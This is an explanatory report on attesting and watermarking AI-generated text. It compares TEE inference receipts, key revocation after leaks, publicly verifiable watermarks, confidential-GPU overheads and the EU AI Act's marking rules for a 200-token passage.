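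Sakurai's TEE Anchor would add such a signature to any of the major TEEs. Every chip has a unique number, which appears in the attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificates. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate containing this number, and the checker confirms that the two numbers match, which takes about 5 milliseconds. This also works against someone who has stolen an attestation key from another machine, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to the number of the chip it came from.

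TEE Anchor is a prototype, but Intel has a similar mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *Physical integrity* reported earlier in 2026 that Intel had not yet released the tools for it. According to Sakurai, Intel was shipping the mechanism with its attestation software by September, but it covers only SGX and TDX. AMD offers cloud companies an attestation key that identifies them, but apparently does not offer this to other organisations.

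These certificates would protect a provider from an outsider with a forged receipt, since the outsider's chip would not be on the provider's list. They do much less when the provider owns the machine, because a certificate that the provider signs for its own server only confirms that the provider has physical access to it. Sakurai assumes that attackers don't have such access and makes the organisation responsible for guarding its machines.

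A project called Proof of Cloud sends outside witnesses to verify who controls a particular machine. But a visit only shows where the chip was that day, and the owner could fit an interposer the following week. The project plans to add continuous monitoring later, but had not deployed it when *Physical integrity* appeared.

### Changes to the hardware

A lasting fix has to change how processors encrypt memory. Current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repetitions and learn from them. The processor also can't tell whether the data it reads back is the latest version, and DDRop exploits this weakness. According to TechRadar, the likely fixes are to vary the encryption each time data is stored and to check that the data is intact and current.

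Intel's original SGX for personal computers resisted this class of attack because its encryption changed with every write, but it protected only small amounts of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up these guarantees on servers to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Large language models need that space, so Intel can't simply return to the old design. It has discontinued the version for personal computers, partly because of its performance.

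AMD has shipped one improvement in its Zen 5 server chips, called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the host's software from reading the encrypted contents of a protected machine's memory. TEE.fail still worked with the feature switched on, because an interposer reads the memory traffic directly. For the flaw behind BadFuse, Shen and Qin propose that future chips block any later change to the stored root secret, but this would not protect Milan servers already in use.

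As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, and Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. The most ambitious alternative is the Trustless TEE Initiative, which aims to develop open chips that derive their keys from tiny physical variations in the silicon, so probing a chip tends to destroy its keys. The signing component alone is planned to take four years to develop, and the complete processor still needs a feasibility study.

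## What happens when a signing key or a watermark key fails?

Attestation and watermarking both depend on secret keys. If a signing key is stolen, the chip maker can announce that it no longer trusts the key, and everyone who checks signatures can stop accepting signatures made with it. If a watermark key is stolen, a similar announcement can't undo the key's effect on the wording of texts the provider has already marked.

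### Two keys or one

The public key that checks a chip's signatures can't create them, so the chip maker can give it to everyone. The green-list method, SynthID-Text and Aaronson's scheme instead use the same secret key to create a watermark and to detect it. Anyone given that key to check texts can also forge the watermark.

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, consider what would happen if a provider published its watermark key. Anyone could mark any text, including text no AI had written, and an attacker could produce so much falsely marked text that people would stop trusting the detector. A provider accused of generating a harmful text could also no longer defend itself by showing that the text lacked its watermark, since a forger could have added one.

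Keeping a watermark key secret also causes problems. Fairoze and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know whether an AI wrote a summary of their medical records but doesn't want to send the summary to the AI company. They also point out that a court can't reasonably ask an accused company to test the evidence against itself. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) describes a company that sues over misuse of its model. To convince the court, the company may have to reveal its watermark key to an outside examiner, and an eavesdropper could steal the key from the examiner.

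### How a chip maker withdraws trust

If a thief copies the keys of a single chip, the manufacturer can add that chip's certificate to a revocation list, a signed list of certificates that nobody should accept any more. The regulator's software downloads the current list and rejects any attestation report that depends on a listed certificate. But the manufacturer first has to learn which chip's keys were copied, and the thief has a strong reason to hide the theft.

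Intel and AMD use version numbers to deal with a flaw that affects a whole product line. Each attestation report includes the security versions of the machine's firmware. After releasing a fix, Intel publishes a signed table that marks older versions as no longer "UpToDate". The manufacturer also issues certificates for the updated chips' new keys. The regulator can then accept repaired machines and refuse the others.

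Vulnerable machines can keep their trusted status for a long time, partly because cloud companies need to install the fix before their machines lose that status. After researchers published the ÆPIC Leak attack in August 2022, vulnerable Intel machines stayed trusted for months. A new version number doesn't help against the TEE.fail attack, because no update can fix the weakness it exploits.

An inference receipt also depends on the key that the software creates inside the TEE to sign answers. Tsyrulnikov's draft standard forbids providers from using this key for anything except receipts, because someone might otherwise pass off a signature made for another purpose as a receipt. Restarting the software replaces the key, but anyone who stole the old key can keep signing receipts with it, because the old attestation report still authenticates it.

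The draft defines no way to revoke a compromised platform. It advises those who run the checking software to follow the chip makers' notices and keep their own lists of acceptable measurements and security versions. These lists cannot single out one leaked key, because blocking a measurement also rejects genuine receipts from every machine with the same software. The regulator could instead block one attestation report by its hash, if someone tells it which report to block.

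### Receipts from before the theft

Suppose a thief copies a server's attestation key on 1 March and the chip maker revokes the key's certificate on 1 June. The provider has genuine receipts from February. In April, the thief forges receipts and dates them February. All the signatures pass the same check, and the dates don't show which receipts are genuine because whoever signs a receipt chooses its date. The regulator has to reject all of these receipts or risk accepting forged ones.

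A trusted timestamp solves this problem. An independent service receives the hash of a receipt, adds the current time and signs both with its own key. If the provider had its receipts timestamped in February, the regulator can keep accepting them after the revocation, because the thief can't get a February timestamp in April. The timestamp also proves that the attestation report existed by then, since the receipt contains the report's hash.

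The relevant date is when the theft became possible, which may be long before anyone announced it. If nobody knows when the thief copied the key, the regulator has to choose a cautious cut-off and reject some honest receipts. A timestamp also doesn't prove that a receipt was honest when it was submitted, because a provider that owns the machine could forge a receipt and have it timestamped the same day. But the provider would have to do this before it knew which texts a regulator would ask about, which makes the fraud much harder to plan.

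The regulator also needs a record of how the chip maker rated the machine when it issued the receipt. A server that was fully updated in February may be out of date by December, and a checker that uses December's table would then reject its February receipts. Tsyrulnikov's attestation hash for Intel TDX deliberately leaves out the certificates, version tables and revocation lists, so someone has to archive these separately, ideally with a timestamp.

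### When signing went wrong

In September 2024, Google's security researchers told AMD about a flaw in how its processors check microcode, the low-level instructions that AMD can update after selling a chip. AMD signs each update, but the processors used a weak hash function to check the signature. Someone with administrator rights on the host could load microcode that AMD had never approved. Google demonstrated this on processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD acknowledged that the flaw could compromise machines protected by SEV-SNP. AMD's private key was never stolen, so replacing it would not have helped.

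AMD gave its customers a fix in December 2024, about twelve weeks after Google reported the flaw (CVE-2024-56161). The two companies did not disclose the flaw publicly until February 2025, so a regulator who examined an attestation report in January would not have known to look for the fix. The first SEV-SNP servers date from 2021, so older receipts from these machines would have been open to doubt for several years.

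Some cameras attach signed Content Credentials to photographs. In 2025, soon after Nikon added them to its Z6III, a photographer showed that the camera could sign a picture it had not taken. The signature was genuine, but the camera's software had applied it to the wrong image. In September, Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, which withdrew trust from authentic photographs as well as false ones. Attested AI software could fail in the same way if a bug let it sign an answer that its model had not produced.

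Manufacturers have also shipped computers with keys meant only for testing. In July 2024, the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of PC and server models used a test key from the firmware supplier AMI. Some copies of the key were labeled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of the key had leaked, and an attacker with sufficient access to one of these machines could use it to approve malicious software that runs before the operating system. Binarly named the problem PKfail and found affected firmware from 2012 to 2024. Manufacturers had to release new firmware for each model, and owners had to install it.

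Some leaked keys can't be replaced. Hackers stole data from the computer maker MSI in spring 2023, and Binarly found that it included Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 MSI products. Boot Guard lets a processor refuse start-up firmware that the computer's manufacturer has not signed. Each machine permanently stores a hash of the manufacturer's key in its hardware, so MSI could not change the key on computers it had already sold. Someone with the stolen keys could sign malicious firmware that those computers would accept. Intel said that MSI had generated the keys itself.

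PKfail and the MSI leak concern the security of computer start-up, not the keys that sign attestation reports. But attestation also depends on many companies handling keys correctly, and one careless supplier can weaken products sold under other companies' names.

### A leaked watermark key

If a provider learns that someone has stolen its watermark key, it can mark new text with a new key, which is called key rotation. But copies of already published text on other people's websites and computers still carry the old pattern, and the provider can't mark them again.

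The provider also cannot discard the old key, because its detector would then no longer recognise older text. If it keeps the key, a positive result could mean that either the model or a forger wrote the text. An independent date helps here too. If a web archive saved the regulator's 200-token passage before the theft, nobody could have used the stolen key to forge it. Without such a date, a positive result under the leaked key is weak evidence.

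Rotating a watermark key creates work even if nobody has stolen it. Phan and colleagues recommend that providers record each watermark version's key, the period when the key was valid, the detector, and the models and tokenizers it supports. A new tokenizer may split the same text differently and disrupt the old pattern, so the provider has to test old text with the settings from when it was generated.

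Every additional key also gives unmarked text another chance to match by accident. If each test has a false positive rate of p and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false match among k keys is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For small rates this is close to k × p, so ten keys at 0.00004 each give about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. The table also includes a rate of 1 percent, the target in OpenAI's tests.

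| Keys tested | Combined rate at 0.00004 per key | Combined rate at 1 percent per key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 | 0.04 percent | 9.6 percent |
| 100 | 0.4 percent | 63 percent |
| 1,000 | 3.9 percent | Almost 100 percent |

A provider that tests a text against several keys can use a stricter threshold to keep the combined false positive rate from rising. In the green-list test on 200 tokens, one key with a false positive rate of 0.00004 requires 128 green tokens. Ten keys with the same combined rate require 132. The increase is small for a provider that changes its key once a year. It is much larger for one that gives every customer a separate key to trace leaks, since it may have thousands of keys to test. Phan and colleagues therefore want providers to state the false positive rate for the number of keys they actually use. If a provider knows when a text was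 written, it needs to test only the keys it was using at the time.

A news search found no report of a leaked watermark key for Claude. The search did not cover other companies' keys, and a thief who wanted to forge watermarks would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Watermarks that anyone can check

Researchers have tried to give watermarks the main advantage of signatures. *DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public detection, which lets anyone run the test, from public verifiability, which also requires that the provider keep control over who can create a valid mark. Even with public verifiability, according to *DHMark*, a positive result shows only that the text contains evidence authorised by the provider, and other parts of the document may have changed.

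*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models*, presented in 2024, proposes training one neural network to mark text and another to detect the mark, so the provider can publish the detector without publishing the network that marks text. Duan and colleagues object that in some settings an attacker could use the published network to learn how to remove the watermark. Fairoze and colleagues say that such trained schemes have no formal guarantees.

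Fairoze and colleagues hide a digital signature in the text. The model writes an opening stretch as usual, and the server hashes it and signs the hash with a private key. The server then generates the following text in short blocks, for example of 16 characters, and regenerates each block until its hash gives the next bits of the signature. With two bits per block, this takes four attempts on average. A detector hashes the opening, reads the signature from the block hashes and checks it with the public key.

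When the model has almost no choice of words, redrawing a block may never give the right bits. The server therefore adds an error-correcting code that lets the detector recover the signature even if a few blocks are wrong.

In tests with Mistral 7B, a small open model, detection took about 0.01 seconds when the software knew where the signature began. GPT-4 Turbo rated the quality of 250 passages from each version. The averages ranged from 27 to 40 out of 100, with no clear difference between marked and unmarked text, but the ratings varied so widely that a small loss of quality could have gone unnoticed.

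The main limit is that most short texts can't carry the mark at all. The most compact version needed about 1,000 tokens for one signature, five times as many as the regulator's passage has. All of those tokens must survive, so a light edit in the wrong place can destroy the evidence. An excerpt has to be about twice as long to be certain of containing a complete signature. Duan and colleagues raise a less serious objection, that attackers could exploit the scheme to forge marks, but Fairoze and colleagues prove that a forger would have to copy a long stretch of genuine marked text.

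Lin and colleagues' scheme also hides signatures in the wording but tolerates some edits. It too cannot guarantee that a detector will verify arbitrarily short excerpts.

### Proving the test without revealing the key

PVMark keeps the watermark key secret and requires the provider to prove that it ran the test honestly. The provider first publishes a hash of the key, which commits it to that key. When a regulator asks about a passage, the provider counts the green tokens and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the count is correct for that text and the committed key, without revealing which tokens are green. The provider can't deny its own text by running the test with a different key to get a negative result.

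Duan and colleagues adapted both the green-list method and SynthID-Text. For a 200-token text, the fastest version took around 16 seconds to prepare and prove the green-list result and around 32 seconds for SynthID-Text. For 2,000 tokens, the times were about 30 and 175 seconds. Checking a proof took less than two seconds, and the green-list proof for 200 tokens was about 10 kilobytes. This is fast enough for an investigation but too slow for a platform that screens millions of posts.

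To make the proofs practical to compute, the team replaced the random number generators in both methods with hash functions that suit zero-knowledge proofs, and it reports that the watermarks still worked almost as well. But a provider would have to adopt the new functions before marking its text, because the proofs would not work on text it had marked with the original methods.

The proof also doesn't show the regulator who used the key. If a thief had marked the passage with a stolen copy, an honest proof from the provider would still show a positive result. The regulator also needs the provider's cooperation, because the proof can't be produced without the key.

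### Publishing half the key

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no cryptographic watermark is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. It proposes instead a watermark with two keys, one of which the server picks at random for each token. The provider publishes one key so that anyone can test for half of the signal, and keeps the other for its own, stronger test.

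In untouched text, the two keys should give similar scores. Someone who uses the public detector to tamper with a text changes mainly the public score, so the provider can spot the imbalance. The system builds on TextSeal, a watermark from Meta researchers that Milis and colleagues list among the watermarks used in production.

The team tested the idea on 1,000 questions, using watermarked answers that averaged about 360 tokens. A public detector helped people remove the watermark only when they wanted to change very few words, since ordinary rephrasing already removes it. Forgery was a bigger problem. The detector accepted almost all the texts forged with the strongest attack, although the provider then caught most of them by comparing the two scores. Detectors that answered only yes or no helped attackers much less than those that published scores.

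With both tests set at a 0.1 percent false alarm rate, the extra comparison raises an unmarked text's chance of a false alarm to about 0.2 percent. The security also depends on keeping the second key secret, and Milis and colleagues do not claim that forgery is impossible. A regulator could use the public half to screen texts without permission. If the provider then said that someone had forged the mark on the 200-token passage, the regulator could not check this without the private half, which only the provider has.

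## What would each scheme cost, and which models could it cover?

A text watermark adds very little to the cost of generating an answer. Attestation requires the provider to run its models in trusted execution environments (TEEs). On the newest GPUs, this reduces the number of tokens a machine produces per second by about 1 to 3 percent with well-tuned software, and by more than a third in the worst tests. Neither scheme covers models that people download and run on their own computers.

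### The speed of a protected GPU

Researchers measure the slowdown by running the same model with the GPU's confidential mode on and off. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that throughput, in tokens per second, fell by 4 to 8 percent when an H100 rented from Microsoft ran the small model Llama2 7B. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found losses of 15.0 and 17.5 percent with two other models on an H100 in Google's cloud. They report these losses as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide the difference by the slower speed. Users also waited 22 and 28 percent longer for the first token.

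Newer chips can perform better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives test results for the B200, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives results for the B300.

| Hardware and year | Model | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, 2025 | Llama2 7B | 4 to 8 percent | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
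| One H100, 2026 | Mistral-7B | 15.0 percent | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100, 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5 percent | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200, 2026, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34 to 39 percent | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, 2026, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | About 1 percent, 6.5 at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, 2026 | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 1.5 percent | Asad and Grunseid |
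| Eight B200s, 2026 | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3 percent | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server, 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0 to 7.5 percent | NVIDIA |

NVIDIA sells these chips, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so both have reasons to prefer low numbers. But both publish their settings, and Asad and Grunseid also report the configurations that performed badly.

### Where the time goes

Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU computes almost as fast in confidential mode as it does normally, and that the delay comes from the encrypted connections around it. The CPU has to send the GPU a stream of commands, and each took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B served eight requests at once and needed about 185 commands to produce the next token for all of them. The extra 12 microseconds or so per command added 2.3 milliseconds to each step, lengthening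 it from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds and cutting throughput by a third.

Processing more requests together in a larger batch gives the GPU more work per step without adding commands, so the delay becomes a smaller share of the total time. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the slowdown on the H200 shrinks as batches and prompts grow. Software can also bundle many commands into one.

The loss of 34 to 39 percent arose instead because, in confidential mode, the standard software made the GPU wait for the CPU to finish reading each token before starting the next. Normally these steps overlap. A patch that moved the reading to a separate thread removed nearly all of the loss, so a provider's software version can matter more than its chip. Wang and colleagues did not trace the causes of the slowdown on their H100, so it is unclear how much of it better software would remove.

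They advise operators of similar machines to reserve 15 to 25 percent more capacity. A provider with 1,000 fully used GPUs would need about 31 more to make up for a 3 percent loss, and 212 more for a 17.5 percent loss.

Large models need several GPUs, which constantly exchange data. The B200 encrypts these exchanges, which made them about 10 percent slower in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Much of the slowdown occurs while the model reads the prompt, so it affects short answers most, such as the regulator's 200-token passage. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight B200s, the slowdown was 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, much less than the difference between these two results.

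The H100 does not encrypt its direct links to other GPUs. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, H100s must therefore exchange protected data through the CPU, which is slow. NVIDIA now offers a protected mode for servers with eight H100s. Asad and Grunseid did not measure models spread over several servers, where confidential mode blocks the fastest route between machines, so the cost for the largest models may be higher than any figure in the table.

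### Hashing the model

These tests measure the overhead of running a model inside the TEE, but not the overhead of tying an answer to a model. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the second for PAL*M, their system for attesting answers, on an H100 with Intel TDX. Their baseline already ran inside the TEE, so the overhead of attestation adds to the slowdown above.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the single-answer test took 14.5 seconds without attestation and 43.3 seconds with it, about three times as long. The team's reported overhead of 66 percent is attestation's share of the attested run's total time. Hashing the 15-gigabyte model took 27 seconds, and producing the signed evidence took less than one. In a session of 50 prompts, the software hashed the model only once, and attestation lengthened the session by 4 to 13 percent, depending on the model.

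A provider can avoid most of this by hashing the weights when the server starts. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that does this and reuses the hash for every answer. The regulator then has to trust that nobody changed the weights in memory afterwards, and attacks such as DDRop weaken that assumption. NVIDIA says that attesting the machine itself also typically happens once, at start-up, and does not delay individual answers.

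### Signing and storing receipts

Signing a receipt can take very little computation. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes signed receipts, similar in structure to inference receipts, for the actions of AI agents. Each is 467 bytes long and takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create, so a billion receipts a day would keep about five processor cores busy. Receipts in *CATP* (2026), another format for agents, are 977 bytes long and take 184 milliseconds to issue, because the software first rechecks its log. Issuing a billion of these a day would need more than 2,000 processes running continuously.

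Storage is also affordable. As an illustration, suppose a provider gives 1 billion answers a day and keeps a receipt of 1,000 bytes for each, slightly more than a typical receipt in Tsyrulnikov's format:

1,000,000,000 answers × 1,000 bytes × 365 days = 365 terabytes a year

This would fit on 19 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, before backups. With receipts of 467 bytes, the total would be 170 terabytes. Attestation reports add little storage if thousands of receipts share a single report made at start-up. If every answer had its own report of, say, 5 kilobytes, the reports would take up another 1.8 petabytes a year.

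A provider that wants to trace edited text has to store the answers too, in a database it can search quickly. At an average of 500 tokens, or roughly 2,000 bytes, a billion answers a day come to 730 terabytes a year before compression. In the European Commission's study of text marking, Puccetti rates the computation logging requires as moderate and notes that established search software can handle it. For a company of this size, the legal duties of storing conversations are probably a bigger burden than the storage itself.

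### Reference hashes and older chips

The provider has to give the regulator a new reference hash for every model update and every compressed version it runs. The software that runs the model has its own measurement, which changes with each software update. The patches that made the B200 so much faster, for example, would have changed this measurement, and someone would have had to review the new code before a regulator could accept it. A provider that updates its software every week would need a review every week, or would have to keep running slower code.

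Someone must also run the service that checks the evidence. NVIDIA has one that compares reports from the GPU and CPU with a list of expected values. A regulator that doesn't want to rely on a chip maker's verdict would have to maintain its own software, lists and archive.

The largest expense may be replacing hardware. The A100, a widely used older NVIDIA chip, has no confidential mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in 2025, so replacing 1,000 A100s one for one would cost about $30 million. Fewer H100s might be enough, since they are faster.

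A provider that also uses chips without confidential computing could issue receipts for only some of its answers. An answer might then lack a receipt simply because of the chip it ran on. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the blogger elsiejang1 notes that Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA's GPUs, and says that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. The latest events in the post are from November 2025, so this may have changed.

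Small models have a cheaper option because they can run on a CPU alone. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Intel TDX slowed Llama2 7B by roughly 5 to 10 percent. Generating text in small batches cost up to twice as much on a rented confidential GPU as on a protected CPU, but the costs were equal at a batch size of 128. Tsyrulnikov's receipts don't yet cover GPUs, but they can be used with models that run only on a CPU.

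### The price of a watermark

To add a watermark, the server computes some hashes and scores for each token, which is little work next to the billions of multiplications per token needed to run the model. Puccetti rates the cost of marking and detecting together as less than that of one step of the model, and negligible compared with the cost of providing the AI service. These are expert ratings based on published research, not measurements of a commercial service, but it is hard to dispute that watermarking adds little computation. A watermark also works on any chip, including the A100s and TPUs that may be unable to attest.

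Detection takes little computation because the detectors for the green-list method and SynthID-Text need the key and the text, but not the model. For a public detection service, organisation would cost more than computing. Puccetti proposes a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, that first looks for signed metadata and then sends the text to the detector of every participating provider. With ten providers, each text would need ten tests, each with a stricter threshold than a single test would use. The operator would also need staff to stop forgers from using the service to perfect their texts, and to explain uncertain results to people who act on them.

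### Proving which weights ran without a TEE

A zero-knowledge proof could show that certain weights produced an answer without revealing the weights or relying on a secure chip. The provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, then proves that the calculation with those weights gives the stated answer. A regulator would no longer have to trust the chip maker.

The obstacle is computing time. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite another 2024 result in which proving a single training step of an image classifier took about 15 minutes, and they consider such proofs impractical for many uses. Proving methods improve quickly, so proofs probably take less time by late 2026. Even so, a provider could hardly prove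 a billion answers a day. It might prove a few disputed ones if it had kept the prompts, the answers and the exact weights.

Proofs about watermarks are faster because they cover a much smaller calculation. *PP-Mark* (2026) reports a projected time of 17 seconds and a proof size of 2.81 megabytes for images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. An earlier version needed 49 seconds and 41 megabytes. Such a proof shows that a mark is present, but not which model weights were used.

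The other approach is to repeat part of the computation. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer into the model and sees whether the model would plausibly have produced that text. This is cheaper than writing the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once. According to Puccetti's survey of three providers' prices in April 2025, reading a million tokens cost $2.30 on average and writing them cost $8.

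*TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) makes this check more precise. The provider saves a fingerprint of the model's intermediate results, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the checker compares it with the results of a second run. The method tolerates small numerical differences between GPUs, and in the team's tests it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision.

Recomputation requires the checker to have the model's weights. That is easy with an open model, but a company like Anthropic would have to give its most valuable files to the regulator or an outside laboratory. The provider could instead recompute the answer, but then the regulator would have to trust the company it is investigating.

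### Models that people run themselves

Suppose someone generated the 200-token passage by running a downloaded model on a home computer. The text never passes through the provider's server, which adds the watermark. The computer's software draws each token with ordinary random numbers. If the download included watermarking software, the user could switch it off.

Attestation also fails, because a receipt exists only if the machine has a TEE and the person running it chooses to produce one. The home computer may have no suitable chip, and its owner has nothing to gain from creating evidence. The regulator would find a text with no mark and no receipt, just as if a person had written it.

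Whether these schemes can cover a model depends more on who runs it than on whether its weights are public. A cloud company that runs a downloadable model for its customers controls the server, so it can watermark the output, attest it, or both. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run it without either scheme.

People who avoid services that mark their output give up little quality. In a January 2026 study, Puccetti considered closed models the best available but described several downloadable models as performing comparably. A school essay or a few paragraphs of propaganda also don't require the best model.

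### Marks built into the weights

A developer can train the watermark into the model before releasing it, so that ordinary software produces marked text. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the text of a "teacher" model that adds a watermark as it draws tokens. The student often learns the pattern imperfectly, while the detector still looks for the original. *OpenMarkX* therefore adapts the pattern during training to what the student can learn, and uses the adapted pattern for detection.

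In tests on three models with up to 8 billion parameters, the detector found 92 percent of marked texts, with a threshold set for 1 percent false positives. Further training, which people often do to adapt a downloaded model to their own purposes, weakened the mark. With a looser threshold, set for 5 percent false positives, the detector found 70 percent of marked texts after 300 training steps and 37 percent after 1,500. The decline from 92 percent would be steeper at the 1 percent threshold. Earlier methods found at most 48 percent after 300 steps and 23 percent after 1,500.

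te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, use a feature of many current models called a mixture of experts. Such a model contains many small networks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The developer secretly picks a few experts, for instance three among about a thousand candidates, and trains them to favour words on a green list. To test a text, the developer runs it through its own copy of the model, notes where the chosen experts were active, and checks whether green words are unusually common at those points.

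Across eight models, this method detected an average of 92.5 percent of marked texts at 1 percent false positives. The models' benchmark accuracy fell by 0.4 percent, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 14 percent. After 1,000 steps of further training aimed at removing the mark, the detector found 60 to 66 percent of marked texts. It found about 80 percent when the team trained a different model on a marked model's output.

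te Lintelo and colleagues designed the method for stolen weights, and assume that the thief never sees the unmarked model. A developer who releases a model openly can meet this condition only by marking it before the first release. Countless copies of unmarked models are already on people's computers, and no developer can add a mark to those. Removing a mark through training also takes some skill and computing power, so it would deter a casual user more than an organised propaganda operation.

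### Attestation on phones and other devices

Some manufacturers install a language model on a device before selling it. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the device to check that nobody has replaced that model. The check is meant to protect the manufacturer's investment and reputation, for example against resellers who install a different model.

The secure area (TEE) of the kind of chip used in phones often has only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory, far too little for a language model. AttestLLM therefore runs the model outside the TEE. The manufacturer first adjusts the weights so that each layer responds to certain secret inputs in a recognisable way. After every 100 tokens, the TEE copies a few randomly chosen layers into protected memory and tests their responses. If a layer fails the test, the device stops the model.

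The team tested this on six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, and the checks correctly separated all the marked models from the unmarked ones. On an Arm-based device, the checks made each token 8 to 9 percent slower and raised energy use by about 7 percent. Running the whole model inside the TEE, piece by piece, took roughly six to seven times as long as running it normally.

A completely different model would fail the first check, but sampling catches partial changes more reliably over long conversations. If someone has altered 4 of a model's 36 layers and the TEE checks 4 at a time, a single check misses the change 61 percent of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, the device makes ten checks, and the chance that all of them miss it falls to 0.7 percent. A 200-token answer gets only two checks, and both would miss the change 37 percent of the time.

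AttestLLM would not help the regulator with the passage on the website, because its hidden marks are in the model's internal activations, not in its wording, and the device does not sign its answers. AttestLLM also depends on a manufacturer that controls the device's start-up software, whereas the owner of an ordinary PC can install any model and software.

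## What do marking laws require, and would attestation alone comply?

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Providers can choose the technology. For a public chatbot, inference receipts without a watermark would probably not comply, because someone who finds a pasted answer on a website has no receipt to check.

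### Marking and detectability

The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 treat marking and detectability as two duties, and a provider must fulfil both to comply. Software must be able to recognise and extract the mark without human help. People who may come across the content must also have a way to test it and get a result they can understand. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

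Article 50(2) requires the technical solution to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. The table summarizes the guidelines' definitions of these terms and shows how they apply to the 200-token passage on the website.

| Requirement | Meaning in the guidelines | Applied to the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The solution detects the provider's marks and lets people distinguish its AI content | A journalist can test the passage and understand the result |
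| Reliability | It separates AI content from other content under normal conditions | The untouched passage tests positive and a human-written one negative |
| Robustness | It still does so after common changes and deliberate attacks | The passage tests positive after an editor has changed some words |
| Interoperability | It works across different providers' systems and marking techniques | The journalist does not have to guess which company's detector to try |

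A provider can combine several techniques, so one may make up for another's weakness. The Act requires this only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Commission interprets feasibility as depending on the available technology, not on one company's resources, so a start-up can't justify a missing mark by citing its small engineering team. A provider can be excused because of cost in narrow cases where marking would do little to prevent deception. The state of the art means accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research.

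The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could face a fine of 300 million euros. The lower of the two amounts applies to small and medium-sized companies, so the limit for a start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros is 60,000 euros. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities.

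### Text that needs no mark

The marking duty applies to AI systems, not to model weights as such. A company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model and sells it under its own name must mark the chatbot's text. Someone who uses the same model for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act.

The European Commission also doesn't require marks on source code, comments that form an integral part of it, single words, image captions, or messages that pass only between machines. Companies can leave strictly technical documents unmarked if only a fixed group of professionals will see them and safeguards keep them inside the company.

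Grammar correction, light polishing and translation are exempt too, because they don't substantially change what the user supplied. If the regulator's passage began as a text someone wrote in Polish and a model only translated it, the provider did not have to mark it. Summaries need a mark, as do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Claude's watermark goes beyond these rules, since it can appear in translations and code comments.

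A coding assistant may therefore produce, in the same chat, a program that needs no mark and a long explanation that needs one. A provider that relied on attestation for the program would break no marking rule, but only because no such rule applies to the program.

### The code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, turns the general requirements into specific measures. Signing it is voluntary. According to the law firm Morais Leitão's briefing *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed this finding the next day. Signatories can use the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, but signing is not conclusive evidence of it.

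For images, audio, video and text inside files, the code requires both digitally signed metadata and a watermark. The drafters concluded that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for such content. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough for it.

The code's 200-token rule does not address text of exactly 200 tokens, such as the regulator's passage. The passage probably still needs a watermark, because the exemption covers only shorter text. The drafters chose 200 tokens because current techniques reach a basic level of reliability at that length, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

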